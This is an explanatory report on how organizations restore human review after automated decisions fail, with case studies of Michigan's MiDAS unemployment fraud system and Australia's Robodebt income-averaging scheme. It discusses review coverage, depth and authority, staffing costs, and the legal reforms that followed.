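# When organizations restore human review after automated decisions fail, and whether it lasts

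## What it means to widen human review

Government agencies, banks and large companies use computer systems to decide cases that their staff once decided one at a time, such as whether an applicant qualifies for a benefit, whether a welfare recipient owes money back, or whether a payment looks like fraud. A decision about a person or firm is automated when a computer system makes it, or in practice determines it, without a person weighing the case. Human review means that a person examines an individual case, before or after the decision, and can affect the result.

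Several organizations have cut human review, caused serious harm, and then sent more cases back to their staff. A reversal is an increase, after such harm, in how many cases people review, how thoroughly they review them, or how much power they have over the result. It costs money every year, while attention to the scandal that prompted it fades, so the reviewers may or may not still be at work five or ten years later.

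### How a system sorts cases

Most of these systems either compute a score for each case or run it through a list of rules. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, sets out the usual arrangement in payment fraud. Each case gets a score S between 0 and 1, where a higher score means stronger suspicion, and the firm picks a lower threshold L and an upper threshold H:

- if S is at or below L, the system approves the case;
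- if S lies between L and H, an analyst looks at it;
- if S is at or above H, the system blocks it.

The review band is the set of cases that the rules send to a person, here those that score between L and H. A threshold is the score or rule that determines whether a case falls inside the band. Small changes to a threshold can have large effects. If a firm raises L from 0.2 to 0.4, every case that scores between those values leaves the analysts' queue and goes through automatically, even though the model and the staff have not changed.

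Some organizations, such as Canada's immigration department (IRCC), let software find applicants eligible but never refuse them. According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, a tool confirms that routine applicants for a visitor record (a document that lets a visitor stay longer) are eligible, and sends everyone else to an officer. An officer still runs the security checks on the routine files, makes the final decision and can overturn the tool's finding. The department repeated in a 2026 briefing note for its minister, *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, that trained officers make all refusals.

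Uber automated decisions that went against drivers. In incidents between 2018 and 2022, its system suspended drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or after poor customer ratings, and permanently closed some accounts when the ratings stayed low. The Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824.99 million, as the European Data Protection Board reported in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026). Uber has appealed the fine.

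### Coverage, depth and authority

Coverage is the share of all cases that a person reviews. Suppose an agency changes its thresholds so that reviewers see 25 of every 100 cases instead of 5, and hires enough people to keep the time per case the same. Coverage has risen fivefold, but the reviewers' powers have not changed.

Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, distinguishes in *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) between human involvement while a decision is being made and human intervention afterwards, at the affected person's request. An agency that offers only review on request may have very low coverage, since it reviews only the cases of people who ask. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, points out that many people have neither the means nor the knowledge to ask.

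Depth is the time, information and evidence a reviewer has for each case. The same agency could keep its thresholds but give reviewers 40 minutes instead of 20 and let them telephone the claimant. In Canada's visa system, officers decide every refusal and are free to approve the application instead. But immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed told New Canadian Media in *Canada says a human always decides your visa* that internal figures suggest officers spend under two minutes on each temporary resident application. If her reading of the department's figures is right, human review covers every refusal but has almost no depth.

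Authority is the reviewer's power to change the system's result, and a reviewer who uses it makes an override. An agency could keep the caseload and the 20 minutes but allow reviewers only to note their disagreement on the file. They would still review every case in the band, but their reviews would not change any claimant's result.

Lawmakers and regulators have settled on similar elements of human review. Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO sought to define that phrase in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The person should take account of the relevant data, understand the system's limits, have the authority to alter the decision, and step in before it takes effect. The ICO considers spot checks insufficient because the cases that aren't selected get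 no human involvement. In November 2026, it still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming in *AdTech 3.0*. According to the National Law Review's summary, California's privacy rules require someone who can interpret the output, analyzes it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives a longer list of conditions, including causal power, which is close to authority, and epistemic access, meaning that the overseer knows when and how to act. The list also includes self-control and fitting intentions, meaning that the overseer can carry out the right action and wants to. An organization can write time and powers into a procedure, but it has much less control over whether reviewers use them well, and studies of reviewers' performance give reason to doubt that they do.

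### What does not count as a reversal

Scrapping an automated system after a scandal widens human review only if staff take over its cases. If the program closes or new software replaces the old, human review has not grown, though the change can look like a reversal. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the hours of home care that people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for those on low incomes, could receive. One of them wrote to ask the state to turn it off and go back to assessment by people, but a state could turn off an algorithm without bringing human assessment back.

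In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, which tells the Arkansas story, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) distinguish abandonment, where an organization stops building or using a system, from repair, where it fixes the system and keeps it running. Of the 40 campaigns against algorithms they examined, 24 had ended in abandonment. A reversal can accompany either abandonment or repair. An agency that keeps its software but gives caseworkers real power to override it has both repaired the system and widened human review.

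Counts of cancelled systems are therefore a poor guide to how often reversals happen. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled or paused. Only 31 had come into use. Another 18 entries were bans or moratoriums that authorities imposed in advance, many on facial recognition, and these could not restore human review because the systems had not yet displaced any. The tallies cover where each system was, what it was for, how far it had got and why it stopped, but not who handled the next case, which is needed to identify a reversal.

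Pausing an automated system does not necessarily widen human review, since cases may wait until the system is turned back on. Compensation repairs harm to past victims, but an agency can pay all of them without changing how it treats new claimants. A company can also stop breaking the law without widening human review. Uber has ended its violations, according to the European Data Protection Board, but it could have done so by stopping the deactivations rather than by having a person review each one first.

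### Wrongful accusation and wrongful payment

Automated decisions go wrong in two ways. In a wrongful accusation, the system treats an entitled or innocent person as a debtor, cheat or ineligible claimant. In a wrongful payment, it pays or approves someone who is not entitled. Deng measures the first as the share of automatic blocks that affect legitimate customers, and the second as the share of automatic approvals that turn out to be fraudulent. The organization sets a limit on each, and the limits can differ because a frozen account and a stolen payment harm different people in different ways.

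Public anger tends to focus on one kind of error at a time. Australia's Robodebt scheme became a scandal over debts that people did not owe, and the batch approval of pandemic loans in the United States over money that went to fraudsters. Changing a system to reduce whichever error is in the news can make the other more common.

In an invented example, a system blocks 100 claims, of which 80 are fraudulent and 20 are genuine. After complaints, the agency raises the upper threshold so that the system blocks only the 50 most suspicious claims, of which 48 are fraudulent and 2 are genuine. If the system now approves the other 50, the agency avoids 18 wrongful accusations but makes 32 wrongful payments. If reviewers decide those 50 instead, the agency can avoid both kinds of error, provided that the reviewers can tell the 32 fraudulent claims from the 18 genuine ones. This is the main advantage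 of widening the review band over only shifting the thresholds, though it requires 50 more reviews.

### Why review bands narrow

Widening review can require many more staff. Suppose an agency makes one million decisions a year, each review takes 20 minutes, and an employee works 1,600 hours a year. Reviewing 5% of the decisions, or 50,000 cases, would take about 16,700 hours, which is the work of about 10 people. Reviewing 25%, or 250,000 cases, would take about 52 people. The table below gives the number of reviewers for other combinations.

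| Coverage | 2 minutes per case | 20 minutes per case | 40 minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 10 | 21 |
| 25% | 5 | 52 | 104 |
| 100% | 21 | 208 | 417 |

The agency that widened its band after a scandal thus has some 42 extra salaries to defend in every budget. These reviewers prevent mistakes, but it is hard to show a finance ministry mistakes that did not happen. Managers can save money by cutting coverage back. They can also keep coverage at 25% but go back to 10 reviewers and allow 4 minutes per case, which leaves the coverage figure unchanged. Review can also shrink without anyone deciding to cut it. If the caseload doubles and the staff does not grow, either coverage or the time per case halves.

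U.S. Bank, then the fifth largest bank in the United States, set its band by its staffing in this way. Its software raised alerts on possible money laundering, and employees investigated them. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, reported in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (2018) that the bank capped the number of alerts from 2009 to 2014 according to how many staff it had. Employees also tested samples of transactions just outside the limits. They regularly found that the bank should have reported more than 25% of them to the authorities as suspicious, and in some tests as many as 80%. The compliance staff asked for more people and lower thresholds, but the bank stopped the tests.

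The bank had been warned repeatedly. According to FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that polices money laundering, two subordinates had told a bank official that the capped system was inadequate, and the bank's main regulator had repeatedly objected to caps based on staff size. When the bank later reran just six months of transactions without the old limits, it got 24,179 more alerts and filed 2,121 more reports, or roughly one for every eleven alerts. That yield is much lower than in the samples, which partly explains the temptation to cap alerts, since most of the extra work would have turned up nothing reportable.

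The tests also take reviewers' time. Deng proposes that an organization automate only where random audits of recent cases support it, and counts every audit of an otherwise automatic case against the same pool of staff time as other reviews. In simulations on three financial datasets, under the favorable assumption that error rates do not drift, this method automated 84.4%, 67.4% and 81.3% of cases. Including audits, reviewers still had to examine 24.1%, 46.0% and 43.1% of all cases. In the third dataset, more than half of the reviewers' work went to auditing decisions the system was already making alone. An agency short of staff will find these audits easy to cut, but without them it can no longer detect its own errors.

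### Four outcomes and a test for fading

A reversal can turn out in one of four ways. It lasted if people still review about as many cases, about as thoroughly and with about as much authority as when the organization restored the review. It faded if review shrank again without evidence that errors had fallen. It was replaced if another control took the place of human review. It existed only on paper if the reviewers never had the cases, time or authority that the organization announced.

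Reversals that exist only on paper are hard to detect from outside. Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that 20 of them restrict only "solely" automated decisions. An agency can satisfy such a rule by having someone rubber-stamp the output. Green argues that this kind of review does harm, because it gives a false sense of security and lets agencies shift the blame for errors onto junior staff. Well-meaning organizations have trouble too. *Meaningful human involvement* describes an ICO roundtable on recruitment software, where participants said a key challenge was ensuring and demonstrating that the human role was more than a token.

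When a new control replaces an old one, someone has to judge whether it catches the same errors. Green's own proposal could be such a replacement. It would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight of it works, and to win public approval before using it. That might keep a bad system from being introduced, but it would do little for a claimant whose case an approved system gets wrong, unless someone can still reopen the case.

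Narrowing human review does not count as fading if it follows a measured improvement, because reviewing fewer cases is sometimes better. In a medical diagnosis task, *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) found that sending selected cases to doctors gave better results than either full automation or spreading the doctors' effort evenly over every case. An agency that learns which cases need a person can reasonably review fewer cases, and a reversal that narrows in this way has lasted.

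Deciding what counts as a measurement is harder. A drop in complaints is not enough, since people may have given up. The ICO advises organizations to track how often reviewers change a decision after a challenge, and a high rate is a good warning of a faulty system. A low rate is weaker evidence that the system works, because it leaves out everyone who never challenged a decision. The best evidence comes from a random sample of the cases that the system decided alone. In the simplest version of Deng's calculation, with one threshold and a single test at 95% confidence, 30 audits without an error show only that the error rate is below about 9.5%. With 300 error-free audits, the upper limit falls to 1%. At 20 minutes each, 300 audits take 100 hours, a small fraction of one employee's year, though the agency will need more time if it has many thresholds to test or finds errors.

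The sample also has to be recent. Deng proves that no number of past audits can guarantee today's error rate without some assumption about how fast errors change, so the method adds a margin that grows with the age of the evidence. An agency that narrows its review band based on a five-year-old evaluation has not met the test. An agency that publishes no error figures has not met it either, even if its system has improved, because the burden of proof is on the organization that removes the reviewers.

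## Michigan's unemployment fraud system since 2013

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began letting a computer system, MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), decide whether people who had drawn unemployment benefits had committed fraud. In August 2015, the agency stopped it from deciding cases alone. By then it had issued tens of thousands of fraud findings, most of which the state later overturned. In the eleven years since staff took these decisions back, the agency has gone through a pandemic and replaced its software.

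### How MiDAS reached a finding of fraud

The agency wanted software that would decide as many parts of the claims process as possible, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of one of the lawsuits that followed. Federal judge David Lawson (2020), in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al*, set out how MiDAS handled a fraud case:

1. It compared claimants' records with the wages their employers reported, and flagged discrepancies.
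2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic messages had 10 days to answer, and people who used paper mail had 14.
3. It applied "logic trees", which were fixed rules that the agency had written, and issued a finding, usually at night.
4. It sent notices demanding the money back with a penalty.
5. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, it intercepted tax refunds. The agency garnished wages if the refunds did not cover the debt.

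The Associated Press (2017) reported that the penalties were two or four times the overpayment. The agency sought $7,095 in repayment and a $28,380 penalty from Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in the case before Lawson.

A fraud finding meant that the claimant had misled the agency on purpose. MiDAS could not establish intent, so the agency's rules used the questionnaire as a substitute. If a claimant did not answer in time, the system recorded that they had knowingly misrepresented or hidden something. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a fraud finding, even if the claimant indicated that the false information was unintentional.

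People had many innocent reasons for not answering. MiDAS reviewed claims going back six years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, so it sent questionnaires to people who had stopped drawing benefits long before. Some had moved, and others no longer opened their online accounts. The questionnaire also gave them little reason to hurry. It didn't state how much money was at stake, although the consulting firm CSG Government Solutions had advised the agency to include this, and it dropped the old form's warning that failing to respond would lead to a fraud finding.

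CSG had also found that the agency's staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought it too punitive, and urged the agency to change that culture. It still proposed that an examiner review each decision MiDAS suggested, with a manager's approval required for any override. Even that design would have favored the software, since an examiner could accept its decision without a manager. The agency went further and let MiDAS issue findings without an examiner.

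The agency may have treated unanswered questionnaires as fraud before it had the software. FAST Enterprises, which built MiDAS, argued that it had, according to a later ruling in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (Lawson, 2022). If that is right, automation removed the examiner who might have declined to find fraud on that basis. One claimant, Hyon Pak, answered three questionnaires by hand in September 2012. The agency made no fraud finding until December 2014, when an employee entered his answers into MiDAS and opened the cases. About four hours later, the system had closed them as fraud. The agency eventually reversed those findings too.

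### The state rechecks its findings

After August 2015, trained staff investigated and decided every fraud case, contacting the claimant or employer if they needed more information, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). Human review thus covered every fraud finding again and was somewhat more thorough.

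The agency also reopened old cases. In a first round with the U.S. Department of Labor, it rechecked 22,427 of 53,633 fraud findings and concluded that 20,965 were not fraud, which is the source of the well-known 93% error rate (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017). The agency's director still cited that rate years later in a letter to the state's auditors, while defending the agency's record and blaming the old system (Dale, 2023).

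The 93% reversal rate is right for the first round but too high for the system as a whole. According to the Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the state reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone. If those findings include the first round, the rate among the remaining 17,800 or so was just under three quarters. The state also reversed 44% of another 22,589 findings, in which the computer had started the case and then referred it to an investigator. Altogether it overturned 43,928 findings, or 70% of those it reviewed, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*.

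The Talent Investment Agency reported that most of the people whose fraud findings it reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to cheat. The penalties were therefore wrong, but Bridge Michigan overstated the case when it described the 40,000 people accused as having made valid claims.

In other cases the overpayment itself was doubtful, because the agency had spread an employer's quarterly wage total evenly over the weeks. If someone earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits, averaging would show wages of $400 in every week, including the nine weeks without work. MiDAS recorded one claimant, Khadija Cole, as earning exactly $733.45 every week for about three months.

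### Why staff had agreed with the computer

Wage averaging explains much of the 44% error rate in cases that staff had handled. Partway through the recheck of those cases, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave the reasons for 6,872 reversals among 14,454 cases. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged quarterly wages, a practice that the Department of Labor later disallowed. The averages made people seem to be working while claiming benefits, whether an employee or the software checked them. In another 15%, the agency reached the claimant and got new information, and in 7.5% it already had information that had arrived after the original decision.

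Outside the wage cases, the agency reversed about 1,900 of 9,500 findings, or one in five. So correcting the wage rule would have prevented most of the errors, but catching many of the others required someone to contact the claimant or recheck the file.

Restoring staff review alone would therefore have left thousands of wrongful accusations in place. Lawson found that employees who decided fraud cases applied the same logic trees as MiDAS, which required a fraud finding when a claimant did not respond. They examined the cases but had almost no authority over the results. In the file of Michelle Davison, another plaintiff, employees' names appear beside all but one step in the relevant period. The agency still found fraud after sending the questionnaire to an address where, she testified, she no longer lived. She won a late appeal in 2017.

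The cases that reached investigators may have been stronger from the start, so the gap between 85% and 44% does not show how much the investigators helped. Human decisions also did not become reliable once the automatic findings ended. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or modified the agency's decision in 41% of cases. That figure covers every kind of dispute, and hearings often bring out facts the agency did not have, but it is high for an agency whose staff were again deciding fraud cases.

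When the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency settled a federal lawsuit over MiDAS in February 2017, it agreed to changes beyond staffing. According to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), it would send fraud findings by mail as well as email, obtain wage records that it could match to particular weeks, rewrite its forms, and delay collection during appeals. These terms addressed the bad evidence and missed messages that had misled both staff and software. The agency said it had already adopted many of these changes since 2015.

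### The law on fraud findings and the Bauserman case

Shortly before the February 2017 settlement, Michigan's legislature made human review a legal requirement. The House passed the bill 108 to 0 and the Senate 37 to 0, according to MichiganVotes' *2015 House Bill 4982 / 2016 Public Act 522* (2016), and the governor signed it on December 31, 2016. Section 62 of the Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Employment Security Act* now forbids the agency to find intentional fraud "based solely on a computer-identified discrepancy". An employee or agent must examine the facts and independently determine that the violation was willful or intentional. The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4982* (2016) also barred the agency from using averaged quarterly wages to reduce benefits.

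The word "independently" gives the reviewer authority that reviewers lacked under the logic trees. But the section sets no minimum depth for the review, so the reviewer need not speak to the claimant or spend any particular amount of time on the case. It also covers only intentional violations, so it does not apply when the agency demands repayment for an honest mistake. Lawson pointed to separate federal rules that require a civil servant to determine eligibility, but those rules were already in force when Michigan started using MiDAS.

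Grant Bauserman brought the most important lawsuit over past harm. In December 2014 the agency accused him of misleading it and demanded $19,910. He protested before the deadline, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. It cleared him that September, three weeks after he filed a class action, and later returned his money. He continued the suit, arguing that the state had taken his property without proper notice or a hearing.

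The agency argued that claimants had other remedies and could not sue for damages. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4 to 3 in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) that people can claim damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch or another adequate remedy exists. At that stage the court took the claimants' allegations as true, so it did not decide whether the agency had violated their rights. The parties settled, and the legislature set aside $20 million for the settlement, according to MIRS News' *$20M Set Aside To Settle Unemployment False Fraud Suit* (2022). In a separate federal case, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, Chief Judge Sutton (2023) ruled for the agency's supervisors because the remaining plaintiffs had not shown a violation of clearly established law.

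### Payment checks during the pandemic

In spring 2020, new claims to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency peaked at more than 388,000 in a week, compared with about 5,000 before the pandemic and a high of 77,000 in the Great Recession. The agency grew from about 650 staff to nearly 3,000 and relaxed a series of checks to pay people quickly. The table is based on the agency's *UIA releases report on potential fraud exposure* (2020), which summarized a review by the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche.

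| Check | What happened to it in 2020 | Date restored or tightened |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic fraud screening before payment | A sequencing error from April 5 let some first payments go out before screening | May 19 |
| Filters that picked out claims for investigation | The agency turned many of them off in April | May 22 |
| Investigations unit | Key staff moved to getting payments out | May 22 |
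| Limits on backdated state claims | Claimants could backdate to March 1 | June 11 |
| Identity documents | The agency accepted verification by telephone | July 28 |
| Ten business days for employers to dispute a new claim | The agency suspended the wait | September 24 |

Turning off the filters removed some claims from review, and moving the investigators left fewer people to examine the claims that remained. Suspending the ten-day wait also made reviews less thorough, because staff had less time to check eligibility before payment. All of these controls were back within about six months, but by then the agency had paid out billions of dollars.

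Deloitte later estimated that Michigan had paid $8.4 billion to $8.51 billion in potentially fraudulent claims between March 2020 and September 2021. According to the Michigan Chamber's *New Audit Finds Unemployment Agency Paid Up To $8.5B in Fraudulent Claims* (2021), about $2.7 billion to $2.8 billion went to claims that likely used stolen identities, and another $5.6 billion to $5.7 billion went to claims that likely involved deliberate misrepresentation, such as false statements or documents. Deloitte also estimated that the state had avoided paying $43.7 billion in fraudulent claims, Michigan Public (2021) reported.

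The $8.5 billion is an estimate of likely fraud, and investigators have not proved each case. FOX 2 Detroit's *Michigan paid at least $8.5B in fraudulent job claims during pandemic* (2021) reports that it partly overlaps with $3.9 billion that the agency improperly paid to people it later deemed ineligible. State auditors said the agency's leaders at the time had contributed directly to the invalid processes behind the $3.9 billion, according to WDET's *Michigan Unemployment Agency Overpays $3.9 Billion in Improper Benefits, Audit Says*. Some recipients of the improper payments may therefore have followed the agency's instructions.

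As a result, the agency once more demanded money from people who had done nothing wrong. Dale wrote that the agency had told innocent people to repay federal pandemic benefits and had since worked with the Department of Labor to waive more than half a billion dollars of those overpayments.

The emergency is enough to explain why the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency relaxed its checks. In its account of the Deloitte report, the agency attributed the decisions to the volume of claims and the need to pay families in distress, and added that other states also dropped the wait for employers. In another reply to auditors, *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context, reforms* (2023), it recalled that lawmakers of both parties had urged it to rush the money out. Fear of repeating MiDAS may have played some part, since the agency turned off the filters because it feared they were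 flagging too many legitimate claims. But the evidence for this is weak. The agency's account of the Deloitte report does not mention MiDAS, and the 2016 law did not require leniency, since it restricts findings of fraud but lets the agency hold a suspicious claim while someone investigates.

### The new system and the current rules

The agency stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases in 2015 but kept the software, which continued to cause problems. Auditors later found that the agency had programmed its fraud detection incorrectly and had set penalties too low at least 49.4% of the time, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) blamed the slow pace of changes on an aging system and dependence on its vendor.

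In April 2023 the agency signed a contract with Deloitte for a replacement system, at a price Dale put at $78 million. The new system, MiUI, fully opened on November 9, 2026. Briscoe (2026) reported in *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* that it handles routine tasks such as initial claims, weekly certifications and job search records, and that officials want staff to spend the time saved on complex claims. The danger, as U.S. Bank's alert limits show, is that an organization short of staff can treat more cases as routine.

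The rule that a person must decide fraud cases survived the pandemic and the change of software, and it remains in the version of section 62 that took effect on July 17, 2026. That version also added a step for ordinary overpayments. Before the agency starts to recover the money, it must check whether the claimant qualifies for a waiver because the employer gave incorrect wage information or the agency made a clerical error. It must then send the claimant a notice with the result, or a request for missing information, and an explanation of how to appeal. The section does not require a person to make this check, so the agency could leave it to MiUI.

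Every January the agency must report to the legislature on its hardship waivers, including how many it granted and why it refused the rest. Section 62 requires no similar report on fraud findings, including how often staff reject the computer's fraud flags or how often judges overturn staff decisions.

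## Australia's Robodebt: checks removed in 2015, restored in 2019

In 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services, like Michigan, began spreading people's wages evenly over time and treating the result as what they had earned. It did this to current and former welfare recipients, on a much larger scale than Michigan. The department ran Centrelink, the country's welfare agency, and later became Services Australia. Its debt program had several official names, but Australians know it as Robodebt. In November 2019 the government stopped the agency from relying on averaged income alone, and it later refunded hundreds of thousands of people. All amounts below are in Australian dollars.

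### How staff checked income before 2015

Employers report each worker's annual pay to the Australian Taxation Office, and from 2004 the department compared those totals with the earnings recipients had declared. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) describes how staff dealt with the mismatches. Richard Glenn wrote it as acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about federal agencies.

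The matching produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so that carried the highest risk. A compliance officer took a case through up to four steps:

1. The officer asked the recipient for payslips, using a legal notice that required an answer.
2. If the payslips did not arrive or did not settle the matter, the officer used the department's legal powers to get payroll records from the employer.
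3. The officer entered the actual earnings for each fortnight into a calculator, because Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight.
4. If every other source failed, the officer could spread the annual total over the period.

Officers reached the fourth step fairly often. The agency later examined a small sample of its old cases and found that 17% of those from 2009 and 24% of those from 2011 had led to debts based at least partly on averages. Michael Manthorpe, who had by then become ombudsman, reported these figures in *Services Australia's Income Compliance Program* (2021) but noted that the agency had not explained how it chose the sample.

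Before Robodebt, staff checked only about 7% of discrepancies, and the other 280,000 did not become debts. The department could not afford enough staff to check them all, so it accepted that it would miss some overpayments. This shortage did not lead to wrongful accusations. Under Robodebt, people could be billed without anyone examining their case.

### From the pilot to the online system

In 2015 the department tested a cheaper method on about 2,600 people. Nearly 70% of the cases ended in a debt, averaging $2,546. Only 40% of the people contacted the department after its first letter, and half of those accepted the tax office's figures. Just 2% appealed. When the department wrote up the pilot, reviewers had finished eight appeals and changed the debt in seven, mostly by small amounts.

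From July 2015, officers applied the new method by hand to 100,000 cases. They no longer approached employers, and they sent recipients an ordinary letter instead of the legal notice. If a recipient did not reply within 21 days, or gave incomplete information, the officer averaged their annual pay. People still handled every case, and coverage had risen about fivefold, but the officers had lost their best source of evidence. The department had made human review less thorough a year before it automated the work.

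The online system started with about 1,000 cases in July 2016 and opened fully that September. According to Glenn, it worked as follows:

1. It sent a letter to the person's online government account or last known address, asking them to go online and confirm their income within 21 days.
2. It sent a reminder if the person had not gone online after 14 days.
3. If the person still did not respond, it spread the annual pay evenly over the dates of employment that the employer had given the tax office, and calculated a debt.
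4. If the person went online, they could accept the tax office's figures or enter their own. When the system could not accept their evidence, it passed the case to a compliance officer.
5. It added a 10% recovery fee if the person had not made contact, or had reported no personal reason for misstating their income.
6. It sent the debt notice, and the normal collection process began.

Officers therefore mainly reviewed the cases of people who had replied with evidence that the software could not process. No officer reviewed the cases of people who had not replied, although the department had the least information about them. According to a later royal commission's overview of the scheme, reproduced on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), former recipients who did not respond could face debt collectors and lose their tax refunds.

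The table uses Glenn's figures to compare the three arrangements.

| Period | Cases | Who calculated the debt | Evidence if the recipient sent none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2015 | About 20,000 a year | A compliance officer | Employer's payroll records, with averaging as a last resort |
| July 2015 to mid-2016 | 100,000 | A compliance officer | Averaged annual pay |
| July 2016 to June 2017 | 783,000 planned | The online system | Averaged annual pay |

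By the end of 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*. It used to investigate that many people in a year.

Most of the savings came from passing work to recipients, who had to find payslips and enter the figures themselves. The department no longer used its legal powers to help them. A Senate committee concluded in the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* that the department had largely outsourced the checking. The tax office told people with simple affairs to keep records for two years, but the department was asking about income from as far back as 2010, and some of the employers had closed. A person who could not prove their earnings now owed the amount the system had calculated, whereas an officer in the old process would first have written to the employer.

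The letters also made it hard to respond well. Until January 20, 2017, they omitted the compliance team's telephone number. People were asked to "confirm" their annual income, so someone who saw the correct yearly total could reasonably agree to it without knowing that the system would then average it.

### How averaging creates a false debt

In an invented example, a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar the recipient earns above $100. A woman earns $1,200 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and does not claim the benefit. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the next 13 fortnights and draws the full $500 each time. She was entitled to all of the $6,500 she received.

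Her employer reports annual pay of $15,600. Divided by 26, that is $600 for every fortnight, including those when she had no work. Someone who earns $600 is $500 over the limit, so the benefit should fall by $250. Over the 13 fortnights when she drew the benefit, this produces a debt of $3,250, half of what she received. The recovery fee raises the debt to $3,575.

This error depends on the dates the employer reported. If the tax records showed her job ending halfway through the year, the system would assign her $1,200 in each fortnight she worked and nothing afterwards, so she would owe nothing. But some employers reported a whole year for people who had left. Casual workers could also stay on an employer's books all year but get most of their shifts in a few months.

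Averaging can inflate a debt when it moves pay from fortnights in which a person earned too much for the benefit, or did not claim it, into fortnights in which they received it. People who moved between work and welfare were therefore especially exposed. Averaging gives the correct total for someone who draws this benefit all year and earns between $100 and $1,100 every fortnight, because each extra dollar reduces their benefit by 50 cents whenever they earn it. It can also favor recipients. Someone on the benefit who earns nothing one fortnight and $600 the next should get $750 over the two, but averaging would give them $800.

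Glenn described one of them, whom he called Ms H. She had left her job in November 2010, but the tax records showed her working there until the following June. She missed the first letter and received a debt of $5,874.53. She disputed it with bank statements and an employment contract, but a compliance officer wrongly decided that she had worked all year. She asked whether the agency could contact her former employer, and staff told her this was her responsibility. The agency eventually reduced the debt to zero.

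In six of the complaints that Glenn set out, including hers, reassessment cut the combined debt from $20,597 to $1,717. People who complain to an ombudsman are not a fair sample of everyone with a debt, but these cases show how large the errors could be, and that an officer with payslips or similar evidence could usually correct them.

### Repairs in 2017 and 2018

After heavy public criticism, the department paused the system in January 2017 and began to redesign it. In a report that April, Glenn criticized the letters, the poor telephone support and the demand that people find very old records. But he was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time" of the decision. That was a weak assurance, because the department had stopped collecting the information most likely to prove a debt wrong.

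Glenn also rejected the common claim that the system had a 20% error rate. That figure was the share of people who owed nothing after they explained the discrepancy, and it had been similar under the old process. But this similarity is little evidence that the other 80% of debts were accurate, because officers had previously checked such cases against payslips or payroll records where they could, and many debts were now calculated from averaged income. Glenn found that the department had never modeled how many debts were too high or too low, and he suggested that it test a large sample.

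Glenn's investigation had also relied on officials who were withholding information. The Department of Social Services, which set welfare policy, had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Serena Wilson, a senior official there, intentionally misled the ombudsman's office in 2017. It also found that Mark Withnell of the Department of Human Services intentionally misled officials preparing the proposal for cabinet in 2015. The commission called both officials' conduct corrupt, cleared four other people, and referred no one for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence. The system resumed after Glenn's report and ran for another two and a half years.

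The repairs did bring staff back into the process. Manthorpe (2019), in *Centrelink's Automated Debt Raising and Recovery System*, reviewed what had changed since Glenn's report:

- If a person did not respond, the department had to confirm that the letter had arrived, and an officer had to try to telephone at least twice before raising a debt.
- The department added 500 temporary staff for compliance work in September 2017 and another 1,000 in early 2018.
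- It held back 51,000 cases in which people had several kinds of income that the system could not yet assess.
- It stopped charging the recovery fee to anyone who made contact before it raised the debt. The share of debts with a fee fell from 71% to 37%.

In July 2018 the department also began using a tool that estimated a recipient's debt before anyone contacted them. By December the department had closed about 67,000 cases in which the tool predicted a debt of zero or one too small to pursue. This spared people from having to disprove a debt, and any mistakes were likely to be small wrongful payments.

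These changes increased contact between staff and recipients but did little to improve the evidence behind debts. The department again allowed staff to demand records from employers and banks when a recipient could not get them. Staff used that power about 570 times between April 2017 and December 2018. Over nearly the same period, the department completed more than 250,000 reviews that ended in a debt, so staff demanded records less than once for every 400 debts. If a recipient did not answer two phone calls, the officer still averaged their pay.

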